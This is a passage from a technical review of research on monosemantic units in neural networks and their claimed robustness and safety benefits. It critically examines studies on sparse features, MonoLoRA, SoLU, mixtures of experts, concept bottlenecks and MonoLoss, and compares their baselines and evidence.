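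Zhang and colleagues varied the number of active features in the sparse autoencoder, and the results fit this simpler explanation. With 90% wrong labels, accuracy fell from 45.9% with 64 active features to 43.1% with 512 and 38.9% with 1,024. With correct labels, accuracy rose from 64.2% with 64 active features to 66.8% with 1,024. Monosemanticity may have changed along with sparsity, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure it at each setting. They also did not test a random code with equally few active features and no particular meaning, which would be a useful control.

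The measure of monosemanticity has the same weakness. Semantic consistency is the share of a feature's activating images that belong to its most common class. On ImageNet-100 it was 1.0% for ordinary features, 7.2% for the sparse autoencoder and 12.3% for non-negative features. But an ordinary feature is almost never exactly zero, so it counts as active on nearly every image. With 100 equally common classes, it scores about 1% even if it responds strongly to boathouses and only faintly to everything else. The comparison therefore shows mainly that the other features are sparser. A score of 12.3% is also low for a supposedly monosemantic feature, although a feature for a concept shared by several classes would also score low.

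The choice of layer matters even more. In contrastive learning, the main network feeds a small network called a projector, which researchers usually discard after training. Zhang and colleagues kept it and ran their probes on its output, because the non-negative constraint applies there. They also tested the features before the projector. Clean accuracy there was higher for both methods, at 68.6% for ordinary training and 69.5% for non-negative training, but with 90% wrong labels, accuracy fell to 9.7% and 9.8%.

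Zhang and colleagues read this as support for their view, since the gain disappears where nothing guarantees that features are monosemantic. That is reasonable, but removing the constraint also removes sparsity, so the test can't separate the effect of monosemanticity from that of sparsity. In the same test, keeping the projector raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 9.7% to 34.4%, which helped more than making the projector's output non-negative did afterwards.

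Zhang and colleagues also compared images that probes classified correctly with those they got wrong, using probes trained with 90% wrong labels. On ImageNet-100, the semantic consistency of each image's most active feature averaged 22.5% for correctly classified images and 14.9% for the rest. The most accurate class was "boathouse", whose main feature activated for boathouses, and the least accurate was "jeans", whose main feature activated for several classes. This may only mean that some classes are easier. Boathouses look much alike, which helps a network both form a clean feature for them and classify them correctly.

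### Noisy images and small training sets

For noisy images, Zhang and colleagues trained the probes on clean data and changed only the test images. The gains were smaller than with wrong labels. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 (in %) was:

| Test images | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.2 | 58.8 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.6 | 28.9 | 30.7 | 33.3 |
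| Uniform noise, strength 0.6 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 61.9 |
| Sketches | 23.5 | 24.4 | 25.2 |
| Stylized images | 16.5 | 17.2 | 18.7 |
| Mixed corruptions | 31.7 | 32.5 | 33.6 |

Monosemantic features did better in every row, and their clean accuracy was equal or slightly lower, so a better starting point does not explain the gains. But the non-negative network still lost half of its accuracy under the strongest Gaussian noise. The results also conflict with experiments in which networks trained to have less selective units were more robust to image corruption.

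Some of the benefit of non-negative training may not come from monosemantic features. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had earlier tested the features before the projector and found gains of 1.6 points on stylized images, 1.6 on corrupted images and 0.9 on sketches, compared with 2.2, 1.9 and 1.7 after the projector. The runs are not identical, but the similarity suggests that non-negative training improves the main network as a whole. The sparse autoencoder is a cleaner test because it leaves that network unchanged, and its gains on these three sets were only 0.7 to 0.9 points.

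None of these tests is an adversarial attack. The code Zhang and colleagues released has settings for clean data, wrong labels, Gaussian noise, uniform noise and small training sets, but none for attacks. The paper is therefore evidence only about average-case robustness, not about whether removing interference protects against an attacker.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned every layer of their networks on labelled images. The monosemantic version applies a ReLU to the features just before the classifier. With only 10% of the training images, it classified 52.9% of test images correctly, against 49.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. The advantage shrank to 0.5 percentage points with the full training set. When 90% of the labels were wrong, the monosemantic version reached 28.3%, against 15.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

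On the small training sets, the monosemantic version fitted the training images less well (83.6% against 88.5% when using 10% of them) but did better on new ones. An effective regularizer has this effect, and Zhang and colleagues describe monosemanticity as one. But penalizing class selectivity, which pushes units away from monosemanticity, also improved test accuracy in one of Leavitt and Morcos's networks, so there is only weak evidence that monosemanticity caused the better results on new images.

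Zhang and colleagues also tested a loss designed to limit the damage from wrong labels. It helped too, and combining it with monosemantic features worked best. This suggests that the features still add some benefit when at least one standard remedy is already in use. The paper does not report whether stronger regularization of the probe would have helped ordinary features as much.

### MonoLoRA and the safety of a language model

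Fine-tuning a chat model on a harmless task can weaken its refusal to give harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a sparser form of fine-tuning prevents this in Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model that is now several generations old. Their starting point was LoRA, a cheap method that freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction made of two thin matrices, A and B:

y = W₀x + ABx.

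Their variant, MonoLoRA, adds three ReLUs, written σ:

y = W₀x + σ(Aσ(Bσ(x))).

The ReLUs set many of the correction's internal values to zero. They also make the model slightly slower to run. After ordinary training, a developer can add AB to W₀ and run the model at its original speed. With ReLUs between A and B, the correction is no longer a matrix, so it has to remain a separate step.

The models learned either to label film reviews as positive or negative, from the SST-2 dataset, or to follow general instructions, from the Dolly dataset. Two other models, ShieldGemma and a BeaverTails classifier, then scored how harmful their answers to harmful prompts were, with lower scores being better. Task performance is accuracy for SST-2 and overlap with reference answers for Dolly.

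| Fine-tuning | ShieldGemma harm, average | BeaverTails harm | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.83 | 20.9 | 88.65 (SST-2), 10.21 (Dolly) |
| SST-2, LoRA | 7.90 | 20.6 | 92.78 |
| SST-2, MonoLoRA | 3.53 | 20.0 | 94.84 |
| Dolly, LoRA | 6.12 | 23.8 | 14.08 |
| Dolly, MonoLoRA | 6.04 | 22.6 | 14.48 |

After SST-2, the average ShieldGemma score was 3.53 with MonoLoRA and 7.90 with LoRA, which looks like a major improvement. After Dolly, the scores were nearly the same, at 6.04 and 6.12. The SST-2 result also calls for caution because, by the BeaverTails classifier's scores, ordinary LoRA did no damage there, with harm going from 20.9 to 20.6. The paper gives a single figure for each setting, with no error bars, so it is hard to say how much of any difference is chance.

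The score of 3.53 is also better than the original model's 4.83. If MonoLoRA only preserved the existing safety training, the score should have stayed near 4.83. Twenty passes over a task whose only allowed answers are "positive" and "negative" may have left the model giving short, empty replies to harmful prompts. Such replies would count as safe without showing that the model could still judge which prompts are harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues for reading safety scores together with what a model can still do. Zhang and colleagues ran MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only on the models fine-tuned on Dolly. The original model, LoRA and MonoLoRA all averaged 0.47.

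The experiment never measured monosemanticity, so even a clear safety gain would be weak evidence about monosemantic units. Zhang and colleagues use sparsity as a "surrogate metric" and report that 37% to 46% of the correction's internal values were zero, compared with none in LoRA. But a ReLU produces zeros by design, so these figures don't show that any value stands for one concept, and the model's own neurons remain as hard to interpret as before. More direct measures now exist. In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) set out to quantify how unreliable the monosemanticity of sparse-autoencoder features can be.

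### The theory behind the claim

To explain the gains, Zhang and colleagues used the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. They gave a network 40 concepts and 20 dimensions, and used a classifier to identify the strongest concept. A monosemantic version represented 20 concepts and ignored the rest, while a polysemantic version represented more than 20. With clean data, the polysemantic version was more accurate, at 58% against 50%. The monosemantic version was more accurate with 90% wrong labels, at 31% against 26%, and with noisy inputs, at 19% against 16%.

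This simulation shows that a reversal is possible, but under conditions unusually unfavorable to polysemantic features. Each concept was present 80% of the time, so concepts that shared a dimension interfered almost constantly.

The paper's theorem reduces the problem to two concepts with strengths x₁ and x₂. Each is zero with probability 0.2 and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The label is 1 if x₁ is larger and 0 if it is not. With room for only one feature, the network can store x₁ alone, which is monosemantic, or x₁ − x₂, which is polysemantic. Zhang and colleagues compare the two by

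J = Δμ / (σ₀σ₁),

where Δμ is the distance between the feature's averages in the two classes, and σ₀ and σ₁ are its standard deviations within each class. A high J is supposed to mean that the classes are easy to separate. With correct labels, J is 6.2 for x₁ and 10.2 for x₁ − x₂. With wrong labels, J falls faster for x₁ − x₂, and once at least a quarter of the labels are wrong, x₁ has the higher value. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the monosemantic feature separates the classes better under heavy noise.

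However, J depends on the units of measurement. Multiplying a feature by c multiplies Δμ by c and σ₀σ₁ by c², so it divides J by c. Converting a feature from metres to centimetres would make J a hundred times smaller, although the classes would be exactly as easy to separate. In the theorem's own setting, replacing x₁ − x₂ with 0.9(x₁ − x₂) raises its J by 11%, which is enough to remove the reversal at every noise rate. The change would not affect a linear classifier, because it can enlarge its weight to compensate.

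Dividing by one standard deviation instead of two gives a measure, Δμ/σ, that does not depend on scale. The calculation is simplest when x₁ and x₂ are independent, uniform between 0 and 1, and never zero. With correct labels:

- x₁ averages 2/3 in one class and 1/3 in the other, so Δμ = 1/3.
- x₁ − x₂ averages 1/3 and −1/3, so Δμ = 2/3.
- Both features have a variance of 1/18 within each class.

The polysemantic feature therefore starts with a lead of 2 to 1. If a fraction η of the labels are wrong, each labelled class becomes a mixture of the two true classes. The distance between the averages shrinks to (1 − 2η)Δμ for both features. The variance grows to 1/18 + q(Δμ)², where q = η(1 − η), because each labelled class now contains examples from both groups. This gives (1 + 2q)/18 for x₁ and (1 + 8q)/18 for x₁ − x₂, so the polysemantic feature's lead is

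2√((1 + 2q)/(1 + 8q)).

| Wrong labels (η) | Δμ/σ for x₁ | Δμ/σ for x₁ − x₂ | Lead of x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 1.48 |
| 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.42 |

The largest possible q is 1/4, which occurs when half the labels are wrong. The lead then approaches its lower limit of √2 ≈ 1.41. When concepts are zero 20% of the time, as in the paper, and σ is the geometric mean of σ₀ and σ₁, the lead falls from 1.74 to 1.30 but does not reverse.

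The paper gives a similar proof for noisy inputs, which also relies on J. Gaussian noise of strength λ adds λ² to the variance of x₁ and 2λ² to that of x₁ − x₂, because x₁ − x₂ includes noise from both concepts. In the uniform case, the polysemantic lead becomes 2√((1 + 18λ²)/(1 + 36λ²)), which also stays above √2.

Part of the theorem still holds, since the polysemantic feature loses a larger share of its separability than x₁ does. At η = 0.25 it keeps 32%, compared with 43% for x₁. But it starts with so much more separability that it remains better. This is because x₁ − x₂ is positive exactly when the label is 1. A classifier with enough data can therefore reach 100% accuracy with it, while the best possible accuracy with x₁ alone is 75%. Random wrong labels don't change either figure as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

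The label depends on which of two concepts is stronger, so a feature that subtracts one from the other is ideal for predicting it. A feature that mixed two irrelevant concepts would have no such advantage, so the corrected calculation does not show that polysemantic features are more robust in general. It only removes the theorem as support for the claimed reversal. The measured gains on images do not depend on the theorem, but they now lack a proven explanation, though sparsity remains a plausible one.

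### Tests on other models

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the image experiments. The closest outside test is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which covers language models. Kantamneni and colleagues expected interpretable features to help when data are poor, for much the same reasons as Zhang and colleagues. They trained probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. Some probes used the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B directly, and others used sparse-autoencoder features computed from it.

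On average, the sparse-autoencoder features did not help when up to half of the training labels were random errors, or when there were as few as two training examples. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example because the text was in another language, probes using these features often did worse than ordinary probes. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". Among the eight features that best separated the training examples, one responded to mentions of living rooms, but another responded to objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved the result on the changed data. A feature with a clear description can therefore make a probe less robust if it is related to the label only by coincidence in the training set.

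Kantamneni and colleagues' result does not contradict the gains on ImageNet-100, because they used binary tasks, much larger autoencoders and only a selection of the autoencoders' features. They also tuned the regularization of the ordinary probes, which makes the comparison fairer to the original activity. Their result still makes it unlikely that sparse, interpretable features help with wrong labels in every kind of model.

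More recent work is also divided. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) claims that single-concept features also make models that link images and text more robust. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders, like linear probes, fail at compositional generalization (handling familiar concepts in new combinations).

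## The case that architecture can make units interpretable at little cost

Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selective units without otherwise changing the network, and accuracy fell. Other researchers think the cost depends on the network's design. They have changed the activation function, divided layers into small experts, tied units to named concepts before training, or used a different training objective. Most report more interpretable units at little or no cost, but some of their comparisons with ordinary networks are fairer than others.

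### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in the feed-forward blocks of transformer language models. The usual function, GeLU, multiplies each neuron's input x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on x. A softmax linear unit (SoLU) multiplies it by a fraction that depends on every neuron in the layer:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

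The fractions add up to 1, so one neuron's share can grow only if others shrink. For example, inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). This penalizes concepts that are spread over several neurons. A concept stored on one neuron as (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out as about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), keeping 95% of its length. The same concept spread evenly as (2, 2, 2, 2) starts with the same length but comes out as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), keeping only 25%. The penalty therefore pushes training toward giving an important concept its own neuron.

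In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and this gap was wider for larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added a layer normalization after SoLU, which subtracts the mean of the layer's activities and divides by their standard deviation. This removed almost all of the performance gap. Models with 1 to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters at 64 layers) performed like ordinary ones 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and training slowed by less than 1%. SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions, with no consistent trend across the other benchmarks.

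To measure interpretability, some of the researchers examined 60 neurons from each of several models without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent one or two minutes reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. A neuron passed if a single rule, such as "phrases relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons passed, compared with about 35% of ordinary ones.

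In the 64-layer model, the figures were 42% and 33%. With 60 neurons in each group, the difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in large models may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognize in two minutes, but they did not test this.

Elhage and colleagues also trained a 16-layer model with the extra normalization but without SoLU. Its neurons scored about halfway between those of the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so SoLU accounts for only part of the gain. They did not report this model's loss. If normalization alone improves performance, a fair baseline for SoLU would be slightly stronger than the one they used, and SoLU itself would reduce performance slightly, which their comparison could not show.

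### Concepts that pass through at low strength

The normalization also lets a concept pass through SoLU weakly and be scaled back up afterwards. In a layer of four neurons, SoLU turns inputs of (4, 4, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) and (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). Normalization then turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1). The next layer receives the same signal from both, but anyone reading the neurons before normalization, as Elhage and colleagues did, would find the second pattern about five times weaker.

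More generally, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the denominator of the softmax, so the model computes exactly what it would with the activation function x·exp(x), which applies to each neuron separately. That function still exaggerates large inputs, so strongly active neurons dominate when there are any, but otherwise a pattern spread over many weakly active neurons can carry information to the next layer.

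Elhage and colleagues raised this problem themselves. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. After normalization, many more of its weak responses were to unrelated text. This was an informal, unblinded check of one neuron, but it fits the performance results. Suppressing spread-out concepts hurt performance, which recovered once the model could restore them. Normalization may also have helped by making training more stable, which was the original reason for adding it, so the recovery is only circumstantial evidence of hidden concepts.

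The blog post *Interpretability isn't Free* turns this into a general objection. If superposition gives a network useful extra capacity, a network of the same size without it should perform worse. Equal performance would then suggest that some concepts are still sharing neurons somewhere harder to see. Adding neurons would not completely solve the problem either, since there may always be a rarer concept worth storing. The post quotes the writer Gwern's warning that a model that only appears interpretable could be more dangerous than one that is plainly uninterpretable. Similarly, a comment in the discussion thread *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* points out that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a model's answer, convinced many researchers before turning out to be less reliable than they looked.

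The objection grew stronger when Elhage and colleagues added a note to their paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their test. The test covers only a neuron's strongest responses, and SoLU favours neurons whose strongest responses are clean, so a neuron can pass while its weaker responses remain a mixture. They had still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand many neurons in the first feed-forward layer, where they had made almost no progress before. That is a good reason for researchers to use SoLU, but a higher share of readable neurons is less useful to an auditor looking for a dangerous concept if the unreadable neurons can still carry it.

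### Equal loss with more monosemantic neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found that neurons don't have to be scarce and that training doesn't necessarily make the best use of them, contrary to what the objection assumes. They generated data from 512 features, each present one time in 64, and compressed them at random into 64 numbers. They then trained networks with one hidden layer to recover the original 512 features. With 1,024 hidden neurons, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In one of them, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one monosemantic neuron.

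The monosemantic neurons had a negative bias, a constant that the network adds to a neuron's input before applying the activation function. This bias filters out weak interference. A bias of −0.3 reduces a real reading of 1 to 0.7, but it turns a false reading of 0.2 into −0.1, which the ReLU replaces with zero. To steer training towards such neurons, Jermyn and colleagues started every bias near −1, let it decay slowly towards zero, and switched off the decay for the second half of training. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with about the same loss as before. The results matched those of the best network trained with an L1 penalty, which adds the total activity of the neurons to the loss.

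The effect on loss depended on the width of the hidden layer:

| Hidden neurons (for 512 features) | Loss of the more monosemantic networks |
|---|---|
| 16–128 | No measurable difference |
| 256–512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Slightly lower |

The results in the last two rows match what superposition predicts, since giving each feature its own neuron hurts performance only if there are too few neurons. The very narrow networks fit less well, because they had far fewer neurons than features yet became more monosemantic with no measurable loss in performance.

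Even the most monosemantic networks kept about 65 polysemantic neurons, close to the 64 dimensions of the input. The method also required rare features, because most features no longer had monosemantic neurons when more than about 64 were present at once. On a harder task, which required the absolute value of each feature, a negative starting bias had to be combined with a slower decay or a higher learning rate. The more monosemantic networks did reach a lower loss on that task.

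Nobody knows how many concepts a language model needs, so the toy result can't show that a real model has enough neurons. It does suggest making layers wider, which takes more compute. Jermyn and colleagues tried to save compute by removing connections at random, but this raised the loss so much that dense layers were still the better use of the same compute.

### Mixtures of many small experts

A mixture of experts can widen a layer to many more neurons without adding much computation per token (a word or part of a word). It replaces the feed-forward block with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Concepts that rarely occur together can also go to different experts, where they don't have to share neurons.

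Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, used 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so Monet assembles each expert from two halves. It stores 512 bottom halves Uᵢ and 512 top halves Vⱼ, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations. Leaving out the constants, expert (i, j) computes

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼσ(Uᵢx),

where σ is the activation function. A second version divides each expert vertically instead, into a left and a right half. Both add terms to the loss that encourage the router to spread tokens across all the experts and to choose confidently for each token.

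An expert is not a single unit, and in the first version each bottom half belongs to 512 experts. Therefore, even a perfect description of an expert may not describe any of its neurons.

Park and colleagues compared Monet with ordinary models of the LLaMA design, trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The average accuracy (in %) on eight benchmarks, without worked examples in the prompt, was:

| Parameters (ordinary / Monet) | Ordinary | Monet, left and right halves | Monet, bottom and top halves |
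|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million / 850 million | 46.3 | 45.3 | 44.6 |
| 1.3 billion / 1.4 billion | 48.4 | 47.8 | 46.3 |
| 3.8 billion / 4.1 billion | 52.0 | 51.1 | 50.3 |

Both versions of Monet did worse at every size, although they had 8–10% more parameters. With five worked examples in the prompt, the better version trailed by 0.7 to 1.7 points, which Park and colleagues describe as competitive. The loss is small, but it does not shrink as the models grow.

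The main evidence for interpretability comes from removing experts. In a version trained on code, removing the experts associated with Python reduced the share of Python problems the model could solve within 100 attempts by 30.6 points, compared with an average loss of 1.1 points across five other programming languages. In another test, removing the 4.1% of experts whose use correlated most with toxic text lowered the probability of a toxic continuation after a toxic prompt from 93% to 77%, while average benchmark performance stayed the same. Removing experts is a useful way to control a model, but these results show only that groups of experts specialize in broad subjects, since the Python result could occur even if a single expert handled several unrelated parts of the language.

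The individual descriptions are less convincing. One expert, labelled "Bay Areas", responds to "Bay" in "Bay Area" but also to "Water" in the names of public water authorities. For an expert that responds to "cartilage", one of the model's own descriptions was of a thin, transparent membrane that covers an organ. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they showed these descriptions only as examples and did not score them.

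### An outside test on chess

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) compared several of these designs on chess in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*. They trained small language models on written records of games, which never show the board. Because the moves determine the position, the researchers could check whether any neuron tracked a property of the board. Their coverage score measures how well the best single neuron for each property detects it, averaged across properties. Their reconstruction score measures how well the board can be recovered from the neurons together.

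MoE-X changes an ordinary mixture of experts in two ways. It uses ReLU inside each expert, so that most neurons output exactly zero, and it sends each token to the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. Routing is meant to avoid running every expert, so the router estimates the number of active neurons from the mean and variance of each expert's weights.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Coverage | Reconstruction |
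|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (GPT-2 design) | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, bottom and top halves | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, left and right halves | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Switch (ordinary mixture of experts) | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

SoLU and Monet, both meant to be more interpretable, scored below the ordinary model. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet's shared halves prevent its experts from working independently. The test is limited because it gives no credit to neurons that represent plans or threats missing from its list of board properties, and because the models had only eight layers. But unlike SoLU's original evaluation, it compares neurons with known board properties, and its results show no sign that SoLU's advantage carries over to chess.

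Most of MoE-X's improvement over the ordinary mixture came from ReLU. Adding ReLU alone raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829, and the new router brought it to 0.840. Coverage hardly changed. But in a dense model, without the experts, ReLU lowered coverage from 0.356 to 0.312 and reconstruction from 0.608 to 0.581.

All these models used the same number of parameters per token, so their compute per token was similar. MoE-X matched the dense model's 4,096 hidden neurons by using two of its eight experts at a time, each with 2,048, but it had 16,384 per layer in total. Yang and colleagues had already found that widening a dense layer improves coverage, so some of the gain may come from width alone. They also started MoE-X from the weights of a trained dense model, which gave it more training than the other models unless they received the same extra training.

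The tests on ordinary text are less evenly matched. The small MoE-X reached a perplexity of 19.4 on web text, against 22.8 for GPT-2 (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better). But MoE-X used 180 million parameters per token and GPT-2 used 124 million, and the medium versions used 555 million and 354 million. MoE-X's lead over GPT-2 is therefore almost no evidence of how interpretability affects performance. Switch, an ordinary mixture of experts, is a closer match because it used as many parameters per token as MoE-X. MoE-X had the lower perplexity in three of eight comparisons with Switch, so its interpretability seems to worsen prediction only slightly.

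### Interpretability as a side effect of efficiency

Switch did nearly as well as MoE-X on coverage even though nobody designed it to be interpretable. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for the same effect in 12 language models, including widely used mixture-of-experts models. For 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of the typesetting language LaTeX, they measured how well a classifier could detect each one from a single neuron's activity. The classifier did better with neurons in experts than with neurons in dense models that use the same number of parameters per token. The advantage was larger when the router used a smaller fraction of the experts. The neurons in Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts at a time, were less clean than those in a Qwen3 model that uses about 6%.

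More parameters don't seem to explain the result. OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only 1 billion per token, did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses all 7 billion. Companies already build mixtures of experts because these models perform better for the same compute. If Herbst and colleagues are right, the same choice also makes neurons more interpretable, so the alignment tax on this part of the design is zero or negative.

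Herbst and colleagues' method probably overstates the advantage, though. They tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it. If an expert's neuron detects closing brackets in LaTeX, closing brackets that went to other experts don't count as misses. The router also does some of the sorting before tokens reach the neuron. They then picked the best expert in the best layer for each concept, which gave a mixture many more chances to produce a high score than a dense model had. The trend among mixtures is harder to explain by these problems, but those models also differ in their data, size and training.

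Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in narrow tasks, not in subjects such as biology. This may explain why Park and colleagues found no experts in OLMoE that met their standard for specializing in a subject. An expert for closing brackets is easy to describe but wouldn't help someone remove a model's knowledge of chemistry.

The essay *A research bet on SAE-like expert architectures* builds on Monet and proposes going further, with large pools of tiny experts that resemble the features of a sparse autoencoder. It presents the idea as a bet that could fail. Researchers are also trying to make a model's connections sparse instead of its activity, but this has so far taken a lot of compute in language models.

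### Units with names chosen in advance

A concept bottleneck assigns meanings to units before training, so nobody has to work them out afterwards. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues (2020) trained image networks with two parts, one that predicts a list of named concepts from the image and another that predicts the answer from those concepts alone. For bird photographs, the 112 concepts included wing colour and beak shape, and the answer was one of 200 species. If the network gets the wing colour wrong, a person can correct that unit and see whether the answer changes.

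On the birds, the best version was two or three percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, where the concepts were signs doctors use to grade arthritis, the bottleneck did at least as well. The loss of accuracy seems to depend on whether the listed concepts contain the information the task needs. A perfect bottleneck could not distinguish two species that share all 112 concepts, however large the network before it.

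Koh and colleagues also tested robustness to a change of background. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes, so that each species had one kind of background in training and a different one in the test. The bottleneck classified about half of the test images correctly, compared with little more than a third for the ordinary network. Many species with different backgrounds share a concept such as a black wing, so the background predicts concepts much less well than it predicts species. The gain is large, but the bottleneck was also trained on concept labels, which the ordinary network did not receive. An ordinary network trained to predict the same labels as a side task would be a fairer comparison. The test also did not cover attackers, who could alter an image to change the predicted concepts.

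Information can leak through a bottleneck much as it can through SoLU. If both stages are trained together, a value of 0.62 instead of 0.71 for "yellow breast" can carry information about the beak to the second stage. The unit would still have the right name and respond mostly to yellow breasts. Forcing every concept to be exactly 0 or 1 limits the leak, but it also discards any uncertainty about whether the breast is yellow.

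Language makes the choice of concepts harder, because predicting the next word takes far more concepts than anyone could list. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, used another language model to propose concepts and an automatic method to label the training texts. Their models classified texts almost as accurately as ordinary ones. For text generation, they placed unnamed units next to the named ones and trained the unnamed units not to carry information about the named concepts. This protects the meaning of the named units, but much of the information the model needs to write passes through the unnamed ones, so the approach makes the chosen concepts interpretable but not the whole layer.

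### MonoLoss

The monosemanticity score of Pach and colleagues, which is based on how similar a unit's activating images are, offers a way to reward single-concept units without listing the concepts. The obstacle was speed, since the score compares every pair of images. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, found a way to avoid this. If hₙ is a vector of length 1 that describes image n, the similarity of two images is the dot product of their vectors, and the sum over all pairs becomes

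Σ aₙaₘ(hₙ·hₘ) = ½(‖Σ aₙhₙ‖² − Σ aₙ²),

where aₙ is the unit's activity on image n. The right-hand side needs only one pass through the images. For two parrot photographs with a similarity of 0.9 that both fully activate a unit, it gives ½(3.8 − 2) = 0.9, the same as the direct calculation. For 65,536 images, the time fell from 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds.

This made the score cheap enough to use in training. MonoLoss is 1 minus the average score of the active units in each batch of images, and a weight λ sets how much it adds to the normal loss. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used it mainly to train sparse autoencoders, where the share of a feature's activating images that came from its most common class rose in all 12 combinations tested. They also used it to fine-tune two pretrained image networks, ResNet-50 and a version of CLIP. Accuracy (in %) was:

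| λ | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 80.34 | 88.05 | 78.45 | 88.04 |
| 0.03 | 80.29 | 88.18 | 78.50 | 88.32 |
| 0.05 | 80.25 | 88.20 | 78.34 | 88.47 |
| 0.07 | 80.31 | 88.29 | 78.50 | 88.32 |
| 0.10 | 80.93 | 88.12 | 78.52 | 88.37 |

The paper highlights a gain of up to 0.6 points on ImageNet, but the gain appears at only one of the four weights. At the other three, ResNet-50 did slightly worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. The paper gives one figure per setting and no error bars, so the 0.6 points could be due to chance. The gains on CIFAR-100 are smaller but appear at every weight. An epoch on ImageNet took less than 1% longer. The results make a large loss of accuracy unlikely at these weights, but they don't establish a benefit.

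This seems to contradict Leavitt and Morcos, who found that rewarding class selectivity reduced accuracy even when they applied the reward only to a network's last three layers. But MonoLoss acted on much less of the network. It caused overfitting when applied directly to the existing last layer, so Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues inserted a new linear layer just before the classifier and applied MonoLoss there. Every earlier layer could remain polysemantic. The networks had also finished their original training, so MonoLoss could not interfere with the early period in which selectivity seems to matter most.

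The evidence that fine-tuning made units clearer consists of pictures. In one comparison, a unit in the ordinary network responded to 2,837 images, and the unit with the same rank in the MonoLoss network responded to 73, which were much more alike. But a unit next to the classifier would also become more selective if it had simply turned into a detector for a class. Whether MonoLoss can make units in the middle of a network interpretable without reducing accuracy is still untested.

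### What the baselines had in common

The studies that report little or no cost did not all hold the same things constant:

| Method | What the ordinary model had in common | Measured difference | Test of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with normalization | Size and almost the same compute | Equivalent to 0.95–1.05 times the size | None |
| Negative biases in toy networks | Size and training data | From slightly better to slightly worse | None |
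| Monet | Training data, but 7–9% fewer parameters | Monet 0.6–2.1 points less accurate | None |
| MoE-X on chess | Parameters per token, but not in total | Loss of 0.211 against 0.213 | None |
| MoE-X on text | Neither kind of parameter count | Lower perplexity for MoE-X | None |
| Concept bottleneck on birds | Images and type of network, but not concept labels | Bottleneck two or three points less accurate | Changed backgrounds |
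| MonoLoss | Pretrained network and data | From 0.1 points worse to 0.6 better | None |

Parameters per token are a better basis than total parameters for comparing capability per unit of compute, because unused experts need memory but little computation. By that standard, the chess results are favourable to mixtures of experts. They are also the only results in the table that combine a roughly fair baseline with a test of neurons against known facts. SoLU had the closest match in size and by far the largest models, but its designers came to distrust its interpretability test.

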